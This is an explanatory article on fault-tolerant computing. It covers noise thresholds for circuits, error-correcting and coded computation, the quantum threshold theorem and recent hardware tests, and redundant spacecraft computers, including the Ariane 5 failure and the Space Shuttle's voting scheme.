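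With the squared factor, reliable circuits are impossible once k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, that is, once ε reaches 1/2 − 1/(2√k). The table's right-hand column lists this limit, which was still the tightest known for circuits according to the essay *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024). Sun shows that past this limit, the output of a circuit for a function of n inputs carries at most 1/n of a bit about at least one of those inputs. For 100 inputs, this means an error rate of at least 44%.

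Computing has a noise limit below one half, but communication does not. A wire that flips 40% of the bits sent through it can still carry messages, at about 0.03 bits per use. Pippenger attributes the difference to the theory of communication, which allows the sender and receiver unlimited computation without errors. Inside a noisy machine, the parts that encode and decode are as unreliable as the rest, and each has to correct at least as much error as it adds.

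### What redundancy costs

Redundancy makes a circuit slower as well as larger, because signals must pass through extra layers. Sun's version of the information argument shows that, for functions of very many inputs and three-input gates, a reliable circuit must be at least about 4% deeper than the shallowest conceivable noiseless one if ε is 1%, and about 68% deeper if ε is 10%. Shutty and colleagues proved that if a set of gates can compute reliably at all (allowing a random choice between designs), a reliable circuit needs at most a constant multiple of the original circuit's depth.

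The extra depth needed for error correction is not known precisely. At ε = 0.001, Hajek and Weller estimate that von Neumann's method uses roughly 31% of the layers for correction, while the best lower bound they had was 0.2%. Pippenger calculated that the share of layers left for computing falls to zero as ε approaches the threshold of 1/6.

Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved that increasing the number of gates by a logarithmic factor is sufficient, and some functions need that many. One example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. Without noise, computing the parity of n inputs takes only n − 1 two-input gates. But misreading any single input reverses the answer. If gates misread each of their input wires 1% of the time, and 1,000 inputs enter the network on one wire each, about ten inputs will be misread and the output will be correct only about half the time.

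Each input must therefore enter on several wires. If an input enters on m wires, the network loses it with probability at least 0.01 to the power m, the chance that all m are misread. To keep the expected number of lost inputs to one, a million inputs need at least three wires each, and a trillion need at least six. The number of wires per input grows with the logarithm of n, the number of inputs. Since each gate can take only a limited number of wires, the number of gates grows as n log n.

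Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) gave this argument in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had announced the result in 1977, but their proof contained errors, and the repaired proof covered only parity. Gács and Gál (1994) then proved the general statement in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*. Their bound depends on a function's sensitivity, s, which is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. An AND of n bits has sensitivity n, because when every bit is 1, flipping any of them changes the output. A reliable circuit for a function with sensitivity s needs at least on the order of s log s gates.

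The logarithmic increase in gates is a worst case. Pippenger and colleagues mention a broad class of functions that need only a constant factor more gates. We shouldn't expect Hajek and Weller's construction to reach the 1/6 threshold with only a logarithmic increase, because it repeats whole branches of the tree. Oestereich and Galvão point out that its number of gates grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

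### Gates that differ, and faults that are not random

All the exact thresholds assume that every gate errs with the same, precisely known probability. Hajek and Weller called such gates "reliably unreliable". Better gates can make their construction less accurate, because its computing gate relies on errors that partly cancel. Suppose the first signal is 0 and the second is 1, so the correct output is 1. If all three lines are wrong 40% of the time, the computing gate is wrong 48% of the time, leaving aside its own noise. If the first copy of the second signal becomes perfect and the other two lines stay the same, the gate is wrong 64% of the time.

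If the designer knows only that each gate errs with probability *at most* ε, the guarantee is weaker. For three-input formulas, Hajek and Weller (1991) could show only that the threshold lies between 0.084 and 1/6. Unger (2010) showed that an adversary who can improve some gates and leave others alone can make reliable computation harder.

Known differences between types of gate are easier to exploit. Shutty and colleagues studied formulas in which XOR gates are perfect and only two-input AND gates err. The threshold for the AND gates is exactly 1/6, nearly double the 8.9% for ordinary two-input gates. A three-input majority gate can be built from several XORs and a single AND, so it errs only as often as that AND. Oestereich and Galvão observe that in Hajek and Weller's scheme only the voters have to stay below the threshold, while the computing gates can have any error rate below one half.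 If only a few reliable gates are available, they are therefore best used as voters.

Errors may also be more common in one direction. Sun's calculation allows a gate to turn 0 into 1 with probability a, and 1 into 0 with probability b. If b is zero, a gate passes on at most a fraction 1 − a of the information, so for three-input gates the argument rules out reliable circuits only when a reaches 2/3. This gives only an upper limit on tolerable noise, without a construction to show how much one-sided noise a circuit can withstand.

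In a harsher model, an adversary, rather than chance, determines which gates fail. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* covers faults in which a gate outputs one of its inputs instead of the correct result. A balanced formula of depth d can be rebuilt with depth 4d + 10e so that it survives e such faults among the AND gates and e among the OR gates on every path from input to output. With d = 20 and e = 2, the depth rises from 20 to 100. The theorem does not rely on probability, but it restricts both the kind and number of faults. For example, it does not cover a gate that outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1.

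### More than two symbols

Tan and colleagues let each wire carry one of q symbols, instead of just the 0 or 1 of von Neumann's wires, and assume that a faulty gate is equally likely to output any of the q − 1 wrong symbols. Their voter takes a plurality vote and breaks ties in favor of the tied symbol that appears first among the inputs.

With very many inputs per gate, reliable computation is possible up to an error rate of (q − 1)/q, where q is the number of symbols. For five symbols, the limit is 80%. Just below that limit, the correct symbol appears slightly more than a fifth of the time and each wrong symbol slightly less, so a large enough vote can still identify the correct one. With two symbols, the limit is 50%, however many inputs there are.

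Small votes benefit much less from extra symbols. For three-input gates and a prime number q of symbols, Tan and colleagues prove that computation is reliable at noise levels below (q − 1)/(q(q + 1)). This threshold is 1/6 (16.7%) for both two and three symbols, then falls to 13.3% for five and 10.7% for seven. With many symbols and a weak signal, the three inputs usually all differ, and the vote amounts to picking the first. Five inputs are enough for an improvement, since their formula for restoring a signal gives 26.7% with three symbols, against 23.3% with two.

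They also tried adding a third symbol. The data are still 0s and 1s, but a two-input gate can output the third symbol to signal an error instead of guessing. Reliable computation is then possible at noise levels up to 1/6, compared with 8.9% for two-input gates without the third symbol.

These gains depend on errors spreading evenly over the wrong symbols. If every fault produced the same wrong symbol, the vote would again be between two candidates, and a larger alphabet would no longer help. The matching impossibility results are incomplete, though *Doeblin Curves* (2026) extends the information-loss argument to circuits with more than two symbols.

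### Machines with no protected wiring

In all of these networks, errors occur in the gates but never in the wiring plan. Much of the error correction is in that plan, which determines which copies go to which voter. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gács (1986) asked whether a machine could compute reliably without such a plan. His machine is a row of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Any differences in the cells' roles are stored only in their states, where errors can destroy them.

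The problem is easier in higher dimensions. In two dimensions, a rule by Andrei Toom stores a bit using only local votes. Each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. A patch of wrong cells shrinks from its north-eastern corner, where a cell's two correct neighbours outvote it. Stacking such sheets, one for each cell of a one-dimensional computer, gives a three-dimensional machine that is reliable without slowing the computation.

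A single row of cells has no corners, and simple majority votes seem to fail there, so many researchers conjectured that any such row must eventually lose all information about its starting state. Gács disproved this. His cells form blocks, and each block behaves like one cell of the same kind of machine, with a lower error rate. Those blocks form larger, even more reliable blocks. The cells continually repair this structure as errors damage it. The number of block levels needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's size, so the extra space and time are each some power of the logarithm of the size.

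The theorem also allows slight correlation between errors. For any k points, each a particular cell at a particular moment, the probability of errors at all k must be at most p^k. This limit is strict enough that a power dip making 300 cells fail together once in a million steps would break it, since even with p = 0.9 the allowed probability is about 2 in 100 trillion.

Gács's theorem gives no practical estimate of the tolerable noise, because it establishes only that some positive value of p works. The cells must also recover after each error, so the proof does not cover cells that break permanently. Someone outside the machine must also encode the input and decode the output without mistakes. Gács considered this assumption natural, because decoding only interprets the result for an observer, and a second noisy machine could use the encoded output directly.

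## Error-correcting codes and the quantum threshold theorem

An *error-correcting code* stores data together with extra bits computed from the data by a fixed rule. If noise changes some of the bits, the rule no longer holds, and the way it fails can show which bits to correct. Von Neumann's bundles follow the simplest possible rule, that every line should carry the same value. But copying is wasteful, because each extra bit protects only one bit of data.

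### Seven bits instead of twelve

Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, started from the problem that large computers had to perform huge numbers of operations without an error in the final answer. The Hamming (7,4) code protects four data bits with three extra bits, for a total of seven, whereas storing three copies of the data takes twelve.

In a string with positions numbered from 1 to 7, the data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the extra bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each extra bit belongs to a group of four positions, and its value makes the number of 1s in that group even. For the data 1011, the extra bits are 0, 1 and 0, so the full string, or *codeword*, is 0110011.

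Suppose noise flips the bit in position 6, so that 0110001 arrives. The receiver counts the 1s in each group:

| Check | Positions in the group | Bits received | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | passes |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | fails |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | fails |

Checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6, which is the position of the error. This works because every number from 1 to 7 can be made by adding numbers from 1, 2 and 4, using each at most once, in exactly one way, and each position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it. The receiver doesn't need to know the original data, because the checks only compare the received bits with one another.

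If each bit flips independently 1% of the time, a block of four unprotected bits contains at least one error 3.9% of the time. Repeating each bit three times reduces this to 0.12%, and the Hamming code reduces it to 0.20%, so the Hamming code gets most of the benefit with three extra bits instead of eight.

The code cannot correct two flips in the same codeword. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, check 2 passes because its group contains both errors, while checks 1 and 4 fail. The receiver then flips position 5, which was correct, leaving three errors in the codeword.

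### Shannon's fixed rate

Repetition can make a message arbitrarily reliable, but greater reliability requires more copies. If noise flips 1% of bits, a million-bit message decoded by majority vote has about 300 errors when each bit is sent three times and about 10 when each is sent five times. With seven copies, there is still a 29% chance of at least one error in the message.

Shannon proved in 1948 that this growing overhead is unnecessary. Every noisy channel has a *capacity*, and at any transmission rate below it, some code makes the chance of error as small as desired. In a memoir of the information theorist Peter Elias, the National Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this theorem the cornerstone of information theory. A channel that flips 1% of its bits has a capacity of about 0.92 data bits per bit sent. So 1.1 million transmitted bits are enough to send a million bits of data with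 as small a chance of error as desired, provided that the sender can encode the data in long enough blocks.

Long blocks help because the share of wrong bits stays close to its average, as it does in von Neumann's thick bundles, so the code only has to correct slightly more errors than average. Shannon's argument works only if the flips are independent, or at least don't come in bursts as long as the block.

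### Computing on coded data

A channel should deliver a message unchanged, but a computer has to change its data. Decoding the data before every operation would leave it unprotected during the operation, so the computer must operate on the codewords themselves, and whether that works depends on the operation.

XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, can be applied directly to codewords. The Hamming codeword for 0001 is 1101001, and the one for 1011 is 0110011. Combining them bit by bit with XOR gives 1011010, the codeword for the correct answer, 1010. Combining them with AND gives 0100001. Its data bits are correct (0001), but two of its extra bits are wrong, so checks 1 and 4 fail. A decoder would then flip position 5 and change the data to 0101, even though no gate had made a mistake.

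Elias studied this problem in *Computation in the presence of noise* (1958). He assumed an encoder and a decoder that never err, with a noisy computer between them, and still found no equivalent of Shannon's fixed rate for operations like AND. Shmuel Winograd proved a sharper version of this result in 1962, which Rachlin and Savage present in *A Framework for Coded Computation*. Suppose a code turns k data bits into n bits, and any two codewords differ in at least d positions. If combining codewords bit by bit with AND always gives another codeword of the same code, then n must be at least k × d, the length of a code that repeats every bit d times. For four data bits and the Hamming code's d of 3, the minimum is twelve bits.

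Later work avoided this limit by changing an assumption. Winograd and Cowan (1963) allowed gates with many inputs, so that each gate could compute a more complicated function and do part of the decoding. They could then reduce the error while keeping the redundancy fixed, but they had to assume that a complicated gate errs no more often than a simple one. That assumption is implausible for a gate made from many parts that can each fail.

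A noisy decoder is a problem even for a memory, which only has to keep its data unchanged. *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (Taylor, 1968) is an early theoretical work that allows for this noise. It uses codes in which each parity check covers only a few bits. If 1% of bits are wrong, a check on six bits gives a misleading result about 6% of the time, while a check on 500 bits is no better than a coin toss. Short checks also need only a few gates, so less can go wrong during correction.

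Taylor showed that such a memory has a storage capacity above zero, which means that with a fixed amount of redundancy, the chance of losing the data can be made as small as desired. In a companion paper, *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), he extended this to operations on the stored data. He considered both components that have a fresh chance of failing on each use and components that stay broken until someone replaces them. In both cases he assumed that different components fail independently.

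Spielman (1996), in *Highly fault-tolerant parallel computation*, showed how to compute AND on coded data without using repetition. His machine lets an operation move the data into a different, weaker code, then converts the result back.

He used Reed–Solomon codes, which represent data as points on a curve. Suppose there are five data values. Exactly one polynomial of degree 4 or less passes through them, and its values at 15 points form the codeword. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than four points, so two codewords differ in at least 11 places and a decoder can correct five errors. Multiplying two codewords point by point multiplies the data, and for bits, multiplication is AND. The result lies on a polynomial of degree up to 8. Such codewords differ in at least seven places, so a decoder can still correct three errors while the machine converts the data back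 to degree 4.

The conversion is noisy too. Spielman arranged the data in a grid and coded both the rows and the columns, so that the column codes can repair a row whose conversion goes wrong. For a computation with w processors and t steps, the number of processors and the running time are each multiplied by some power of log w. The chance of failure is at most t × exp(−w^¼). Per step, this bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for 10,000 processors and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for 100 million.

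Spielman assumed that every processor has a constant chance of error at each step. Like Gács, he also assumed that someone outside the machine encodes the input and decodes the output. Spielman quotes Elias, who called von Neumann's results a "triumph" but said they resembled work on communication from before information theory.

Rachlin and Savage model a different compromise, in which most gates are small and noisy but a few large, reliable ones occasionally decode and re-encode the data. Having some reliable gates lets an engineer choose from more kinds of code.

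### Checksums for matrix arithmetic

It is easier to find a code for one particular computation than for all computations. The best-known example is a method for matrices that Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published in 1984. Before multiplying two matrices, the computer adds a row of column totals to the first and a column of row totals to the second. Suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The extra row is (4, 6) and the extra column contains 11 and 15. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives:

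| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column total | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The multiplication itself produces the totals in the last row and column, and they equal the sums of the other entries. If a fault changes the 50 to 57, row 2 adds up to 100 instead of 93, and column 2 to 79 instead of 72. The error must be where that row and column meet, and subtracting the excess of 7 corrects it.

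For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the enlarged multiplication takes about 0.2% more work, compared with 200% more for running three copies. But the checks do not catch a wrong number in the original matrices, because the totals are calculated from those same numbers. Rounding in ordinary decimal arithmetic also causes small differences that the checks must allow for, so an error smaller than this allowance goes unnoticed.

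Such methods have become attractive again because operators of large data centres report growing numbers of silent data errors, in which a processor returns a wrong result without warning. Zuo, Ma and colleagues propose coded computation as a lower-overhead defence in *Tolerate Silent Data Errors with Coded Computation*.

### The quantum threshold theorem

Quantum computers depend on error correction far more than ordinary ones because their parts are much less reliable. They store data in *qubits*, which can be in state 0, state 1 or a combination of the two. Measuring a qubit destroys the combination, and the laws of physics rule out copying an unknown state, so an engineer can't protect a qubit by making three copies and taking a majority vote. A qubit's state can also drift slightly instead of flipping between 0 and 1. Aharonov and Ben-Or recall in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation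 With Constant Error Rate* that some scientists thought these facts made it impossible to protect quantum information.

Parity checks avoid this problem because they reveal whether qubits agree without revealing the data. A quantum code spreads one *logical qubit* over several physical ones, and only the checks are measured. The measurement also turns a small drift into either no error or a complete flip. The two basic kinds of flip are bit flips, which exchange 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the relation between the two parts of a combination. A code that can correct both can correct any error on a single qubit. Andrew Steane's seven-qubit code does this by using Hamming's three checks twice, once for each kind of flip.

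A quantum computer can reliably run a computation of any length if the error rate per operation is below some fixed value. The extra qubits and time grow only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. This result is called the *quantum threshold theorem*. Aharonov and Ben-Or, Alexei Kitaev, and the team of Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek proved it independently in the 1990s.

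Aharonov and Ben-Or replace every qubit with a coded block and every gate with a procedure that acts on blocks, followed by error correction. They then treat the result as a new machine and encode it again, much as Gács built blocks out of blocks. This repeated encoding is called *concatenation*.

Suppose a code can correct one fault in a block, and there are 100 pairs of places where two faults together would do harm. If each place fails independently with probability p, the encoded operation fails with probability of about 100p². This is lower than p only if p is below 1%, so 1% is the threshold. With a physical error rate of 0.1%, the error rate falls as follows:

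| Levels of coding | Error rate | Qubits per logical qubit, with a seven-qubit code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 7 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 49 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 343 |

The last column leaves out the extra qubits used to measure the checks. Each level multiplies the number of qubits by seven and squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. A fourth level would reduce the error rate to 10⁻¹⁸. Above the threshold, squaring increases the ratio, so a 2% error rate becomes 4% after one level and 16% after two.

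The figures in this example are realistic. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026) reports a threshold of about 1% for a family of codes built from Hamming codes, and tests them at an error rate of 0.1%. The early proofs guaranteed much lower thresholds. Aharonov and Ben-Or calculated one of about one in a million. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, in *Resilient Quantum Computation*, described their values as too pessimistic, partly because they had assumed the most damaging errors that independence allows. The threshold also depends on the type of noise. For the surface code, a popular design in which qubits form a flat grid, *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) found values from 0.5% to 1.14% per gate under different common assumptions.

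The theorem has other conditions besides a low error rate. The machine must work on many qubits at once, or errors build up in the waiting qubits faster than it can correct them. It also needs a supply of fresh qubits during the computation. Most importantly, faults must be independent in space and time, or at least their correlation must fall exponentially with distance and delay. Aharonov and Ben-Or thought real machines would probably meet this last condition.

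### Testing the noise assumptions

The clearest test is to make a code larger and see whether its failure rate falls as fast as the theory predicts. A code's size is usually given as its *distance* d, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can turn one valid state into another. A failure takes about (d + 1)/2 errors, so it takes one more error each time the distance increases by two. If errors are independent, each such increase should reduce the failure rate by the same factor.

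*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024) reports this test on Google's Willow chips. Increasing the distance from 3 to 5, and then from 5 to 7, reduced the error rate by a factor of 2.14 each time. At distance 7, the code used 101 qubits and failed in 0.143% of correction cycles. Its logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. At this rate of improvement, reaching an error rate of one in a million would require a distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits.

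The team could not build a surface code of that size, so it looked for rarer faults with a repetition code, which corrects only one of the two kinds of flip but needs far fewer qubits. Over 20 billion cycles, the error rate at first fell by a factor of 8.4 with each step up in code distance. Beyond a distance of 15 the improvement slowed, and the rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. Six large bursts of errors, about one an hour or one every three billion cycles, caused the failures at the greatest distances. Each burst hit roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at the same time.

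Earlier chips had a much higher floor, about 10⁻⁶, because bursts of errors occurred about every ten seconds. Google Quantum AI credits the improvement to a change in qubit design that protects the qubits from high-energy radiation.

*Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traced the remaining bursts to radiation as well. An impact lowers the frequencies of many qubits at once by up to 3 MHz for about a millisecond, or roughly a thousand correction cycles. A 1 MHz shift can turn a qubit's phase through a full circle in a single cycle. When the researchers ran a repetition code on one part of a chip and monitored the qubits next to it, bursts of errors in the code coincided with phase errors in the neighbouring qubits. *Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits* (Binney, Pinckney and colleagues,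 2026) also measured correlated errors from vibrations in the refrigerator that cools the chip, and developed a way to distinguish them from errors caused by radiation.

The strongest error suppression so far comes from a different kind of machine, which holds single charged atoms in a trap. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Errors fell about 12-fold with each increase in distance, to roughly 5 in a million per cycle at distance 7. Hughes (2026) reported this as a record in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. The distance-3 code has seven data qubits, like Steane's.

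Errors more than one cycle apart showed no significant correlation. This supports the independence assumption, but only for fairly common faults. The distance-7 test ran for 580,000 cycles in total and produced three failures. A burst that occurs once in three billion cycles, as on Google's chip, would almost certainly not have appeared in so short a test.

Part of the improvement came from removing a source of correlated errors. An atom sometimes leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1, and any gate that then uses it can spread errors to other qubits. The Helios team used lasers to return such atoms to those two states. This reduced the error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5, so the larger code benefited more.

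Larger codes have also reduced errors on other machines. Ivezic (2026), in *Surface Code Scaling on IBM Heavy-Hex Heron Processors*, reports this result for the surface code on IBM chips whose wiring was not designed for it. According to *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), Atom Computing has seen errors fall as the code gets larger in a machine made of uncharged atoms.

Most of these results are about storing a logical qubit. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) treats computing with logical qubits, and decoding fast enough to keep up with the machine, as separate achievements. Lavasani and colleagues tested some logical gates, and the error rate per two-qubit operation fell from 0.095% without a code to 0.007% at distance 5, but they decoded the results after the experiment.

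A computer can apply those gates to each physical qubit in a block separately, so a fault in one qubit doesn't spread to the others. At least one gate needed for general computation doesn't work this way, so quantum codes have a hard case much like AND. The usual solution is to prepare a *magic state* in advance and use it up to perform the gate. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google has made such states on Willow with an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. In November 2026, Perlin, He and colleagues ran two small but complete algorithms in which every component was fault-tolerant (*Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*).

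### What every code needs

A code can correct errors only if the parts of a correct output have a known relation to one another and errors rarely hit many of those parts at once. Google's hourly error bursts violate the second requirement, and a longer code cannot make up for that. The first requirement is often harder to meet outside storage and communication. Matrix products have row and column totals that must agree, but most programs have no such property, or none that anyone has found. The only relation available for every computation with a single correct result is that repeated runs should give the same answer. Engineers therefore fall back on copying, a wasteful code, when they need to protect a whole computer.

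## Redundant computers in service

*N-modular redundancy* means running N copies of a module, which can be anything from an adding circuit to a complete computer, and voting on their outputs. With three copies, it is called *triple modular redundancy*, or TMR.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, studied modules that fail permanently, unlike von Neumann's noisy gates, which err at random and then work again. Their machines could not be repaired during a mission. They wanted a computer with a 95% chance of surviving about 100 hours, at a time when computers lasted about 100 hours on average. Without redundancy, every component would have had to last about twenty times longer.

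### When three copies beat one

Let R be the probability that a module survives the mission. If failures are independent and the voter works with probability R_voter, von Neumann's formula for a vote, rewritten in terms of survival instead of error, gives

R_system = R_voter(3R² − 2R³)

With a perfect voter, three copies are more reliable than one when 3R² − 2R³ > R, where R is the reliability of a single copy. Subtracting R and factoring gives R(1 − R)(2R − 1) > 0, which holds only if R is above one half.

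Even a good module's chance of still working eventually falls to 50%, where a voted trio is no more reliable than a single module. If a module fails at a constant rate λ, it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), which reaches 50% at t = ln2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. Suppose λ is one failure per 10,000 hours. On a 10-hour flight, a single module fails with probability 1 in 1,000, and a voted trio with probability 3 in a million. The two are equally reliable at 6,931 hours, and by 10,000 hours the single module has a 37% chance of still working, against 31% for the trio.

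The trio also has a shorter mean life than a single module. With three modules running, the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) on average. The vote then needs both remaining modules, and one of them fails after another 1/(2λ) on average. The trio's mean life is therefore 5/(6λ), or 8,333 hours in the example, compared with 10,000 hours for one module.

For any odd number of copies N, the majority survives with probability

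R_N = Σ C(N, i) Rⁱ(1 − R)^(N−i), summed from i = (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, i) counts combinations, as before. Extra copies make early failures much rarer but shorten the mean life further:

| Copies | Chance of failure if each copy fails 1% of the time | Mean life compared with one module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.76 |

Two copies can reveal an error but not which copy made it, as lecture notes from Florida State University point out.

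A machine can last longer if it changes its own wiring after a failure. NASA's *Redundancy*, a guide to computers for spacecraft, describes a system that switches off the failed module together with one of the two good ones. This helps because one module lasts longer on average than a pair that must both work. The mean life rises to 1/(3λ) + 1/λ, or 4/(3λ), which is 60% longer than for ordinary TMR. Keeping the second good module as a spare extends the mean life further.

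### Voters that can fail

A single voter is in series with the rest of the system and limits its reliability, as the last gate did in von Neumann's networks. If modules fail 1% of the time and the voter 0.1% of the time, the system fails 0.13% of the time, mostly because of the voter. Triplication with a perfect voter multiplies a module's reliability by at most 9/8, when the module is 75% reliable. If the voter is less than 8/9 (about 89%) reliable, triplication therefore can't improve on a single module, however reliable that module is.

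Designers therefore keep the voter much simpler than the modules. They can also triplicate it or vote at several stages. Lyons and Vanderkulk's design does all of this. It divides the computer into m modules, makes three copies of each, and puts separate voting circuits in front of every copy. A broken voter then does no more harm than a broken module, and the next vote corrects the error. With the failure rates above, a stage fails 0.036% of the time instead of 0.13%. Dividing the computer also helps because two failures in different copies do harm only if they hit the same stage.

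If the original computer has reliability R₀, and the voting circuits in front of each module have reliability R_v, the whole machine has reliability

R = (3R_v²R₀^(2/m) − 2R_v³R₀^(3/m))^m

The table applies this to a mission as long as the original computer's mean life, so R₀ is 37%. The last column uses Lyons and Vanderkulk's assumption that failure rates are proportional to the amount of circuitry.

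| Modules | Reliability with perfect voters | Reliability if R_v = 99.9% | Size compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 30.6% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| 67 | 95.7% | 95.2% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 96.4% | 33 |

Triplicating the computer as a single block makes it less reliable. Dividing it into smaller modules and triplicating each one improves reliability, but because voters can also fail, further division stops helping at about 1,000 modules, when a module is as likely to fail as the voting circuits in front of it. Voters make up half of a machine with that many modules. For the 95% target, 67 modules are enough, and the machine is little more than half the size of the 1,000-module one.

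Real computers do not divide so neatly, because one module, such as a timing generator, may drive many others. If a designer triplicates the generator without voting on its output, one broken generator disables all the modules it drives in its copy of the machine. The corresponding modules in the other two copies must then all work. Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated that three such generators are better than one only for missions shorter than about a fifth of the driven modules' combined mean life.

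Early designers of redundant spacecraft computers triplicated individual gates, according to NASA's guide. As components improved, a voter became about as likely to fail as the gate it checked, and soldered joints and connector pins became a large part of the risk. Designers then copied larger modules instead, which required fewer voters and connections.

The logic section of the guidance computer in the Saturn V Moon rocket had seven triplicated modules, with an average of ten voted outputs each. NASA estimated that this section was about twenty times as reliable over 250 hours as a version without triplication, and it used about three and a half times as many components. The memory needed only two copies, because a parity check could show which one was wrong. *Application of redundancy in the Saturn 5 guidance and control system* also describes redundancy at other levels, from individual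 resistors and relays to whole subsystems.

Voting also hides failures. If one of three modules is already broken at launch, the outputs look normal, but the flight depends on both of the others working. The Saturn V therefore carried circuits that alerted the ground equipment whenever a voter's inputs differed.

### Failures that copies share

All these figures assume that modules fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event or defect that makes several copies fail together, such as a loss of power or a mistake in a program that every copy runs. The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to allow for it. It assumes that a share β of each module's failures come from causes that disable all the copies at once, and that the rest are independent. A trio of modules that each fail with probability q then fails with a probability of about

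βq + 3((1 − β)q)²

If each computer fails with probability q = 0.01, and β = 10% of those failures affect every copy at once, then shared failures contribute 0.001 to the failure probability of a triplicated system with majority voting. Independent failures of two or more computers add about 0.00024. Triplication therefore makes failure about eight times less likely, compared with 34 times if all failures were independent. Five copies would reduce the independent part to 0.000007, but the total would still be just over 0.001.

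As modules improve, shared failures make up a larger fraction of system failures, because their probability falls in proportion to q, while that of independent failures falls in proportion to q². If q falls to 0.0001, shared failures outnumber independent ones by about 400 to 1. The model is crude, since a real defect may disable only two copies out of five, and β is hard to measure in a system that rarely fails. But it shows why an engineer with three good copies should usually look for shared causes before adding a fourth.

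The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, ended because of a defect shared by its two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The systems had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the official inquiry's findings.

About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, each unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one. The number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the 16-bit format can hold. Most of the software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly early in its flight. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed within about one 72-millisecond data cycle. The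 main computer then had no working unit to switch to, and it treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The calculation that failed was useful only before lift-off, but engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. They had also identified seven variables whose conversion might cause such an error, but protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload.

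Neither unit had a hardware fault. The rule that a unit should shut down after an error made sense for random hardware failures, because a healthy backup could take over, and Lions attributes the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only such failures. Adding more copies of the unit would not have helped, because they would have shut down from the same defect. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the defect, but nobody ran one.

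The European Space Agency then promised to review how its software handled double failures, according to its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also advises confining such errors to the task in which they occur, where feasible, and devising backups for them.

### The Space Shuttle's four computers and its backup

NASA had worried about a shared software error long before Ariane 5. The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* describes how four of them ran the same program on the same data during launch and landing. For the most critical controls, each computer sent its commands to a different one of four hydraulic channels, with no central voter. The channels pushed together on the mechanism that moved a control surface. If one channel pushed against the others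 for too long, the mechanism bypassed it. Because the hydraulics could absorb wrong commands from one computer, the other computers did not have to detect the failure immediately.

Each computer also added up its critical outputs and sent the total to the others for comparison. The computers had to stay closely synchronised, because even working computers produce different commands if they read a changing sensor at slightly different moments.

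After two failures, the remaining pair could detect a disagreement but had to rely partly on self-tests to decide which computer was wrong. Sklaroff shows that a pair is better than a single computer only if it identifies the failed one more than half the time, because a pair has twice as many chances of a failure.

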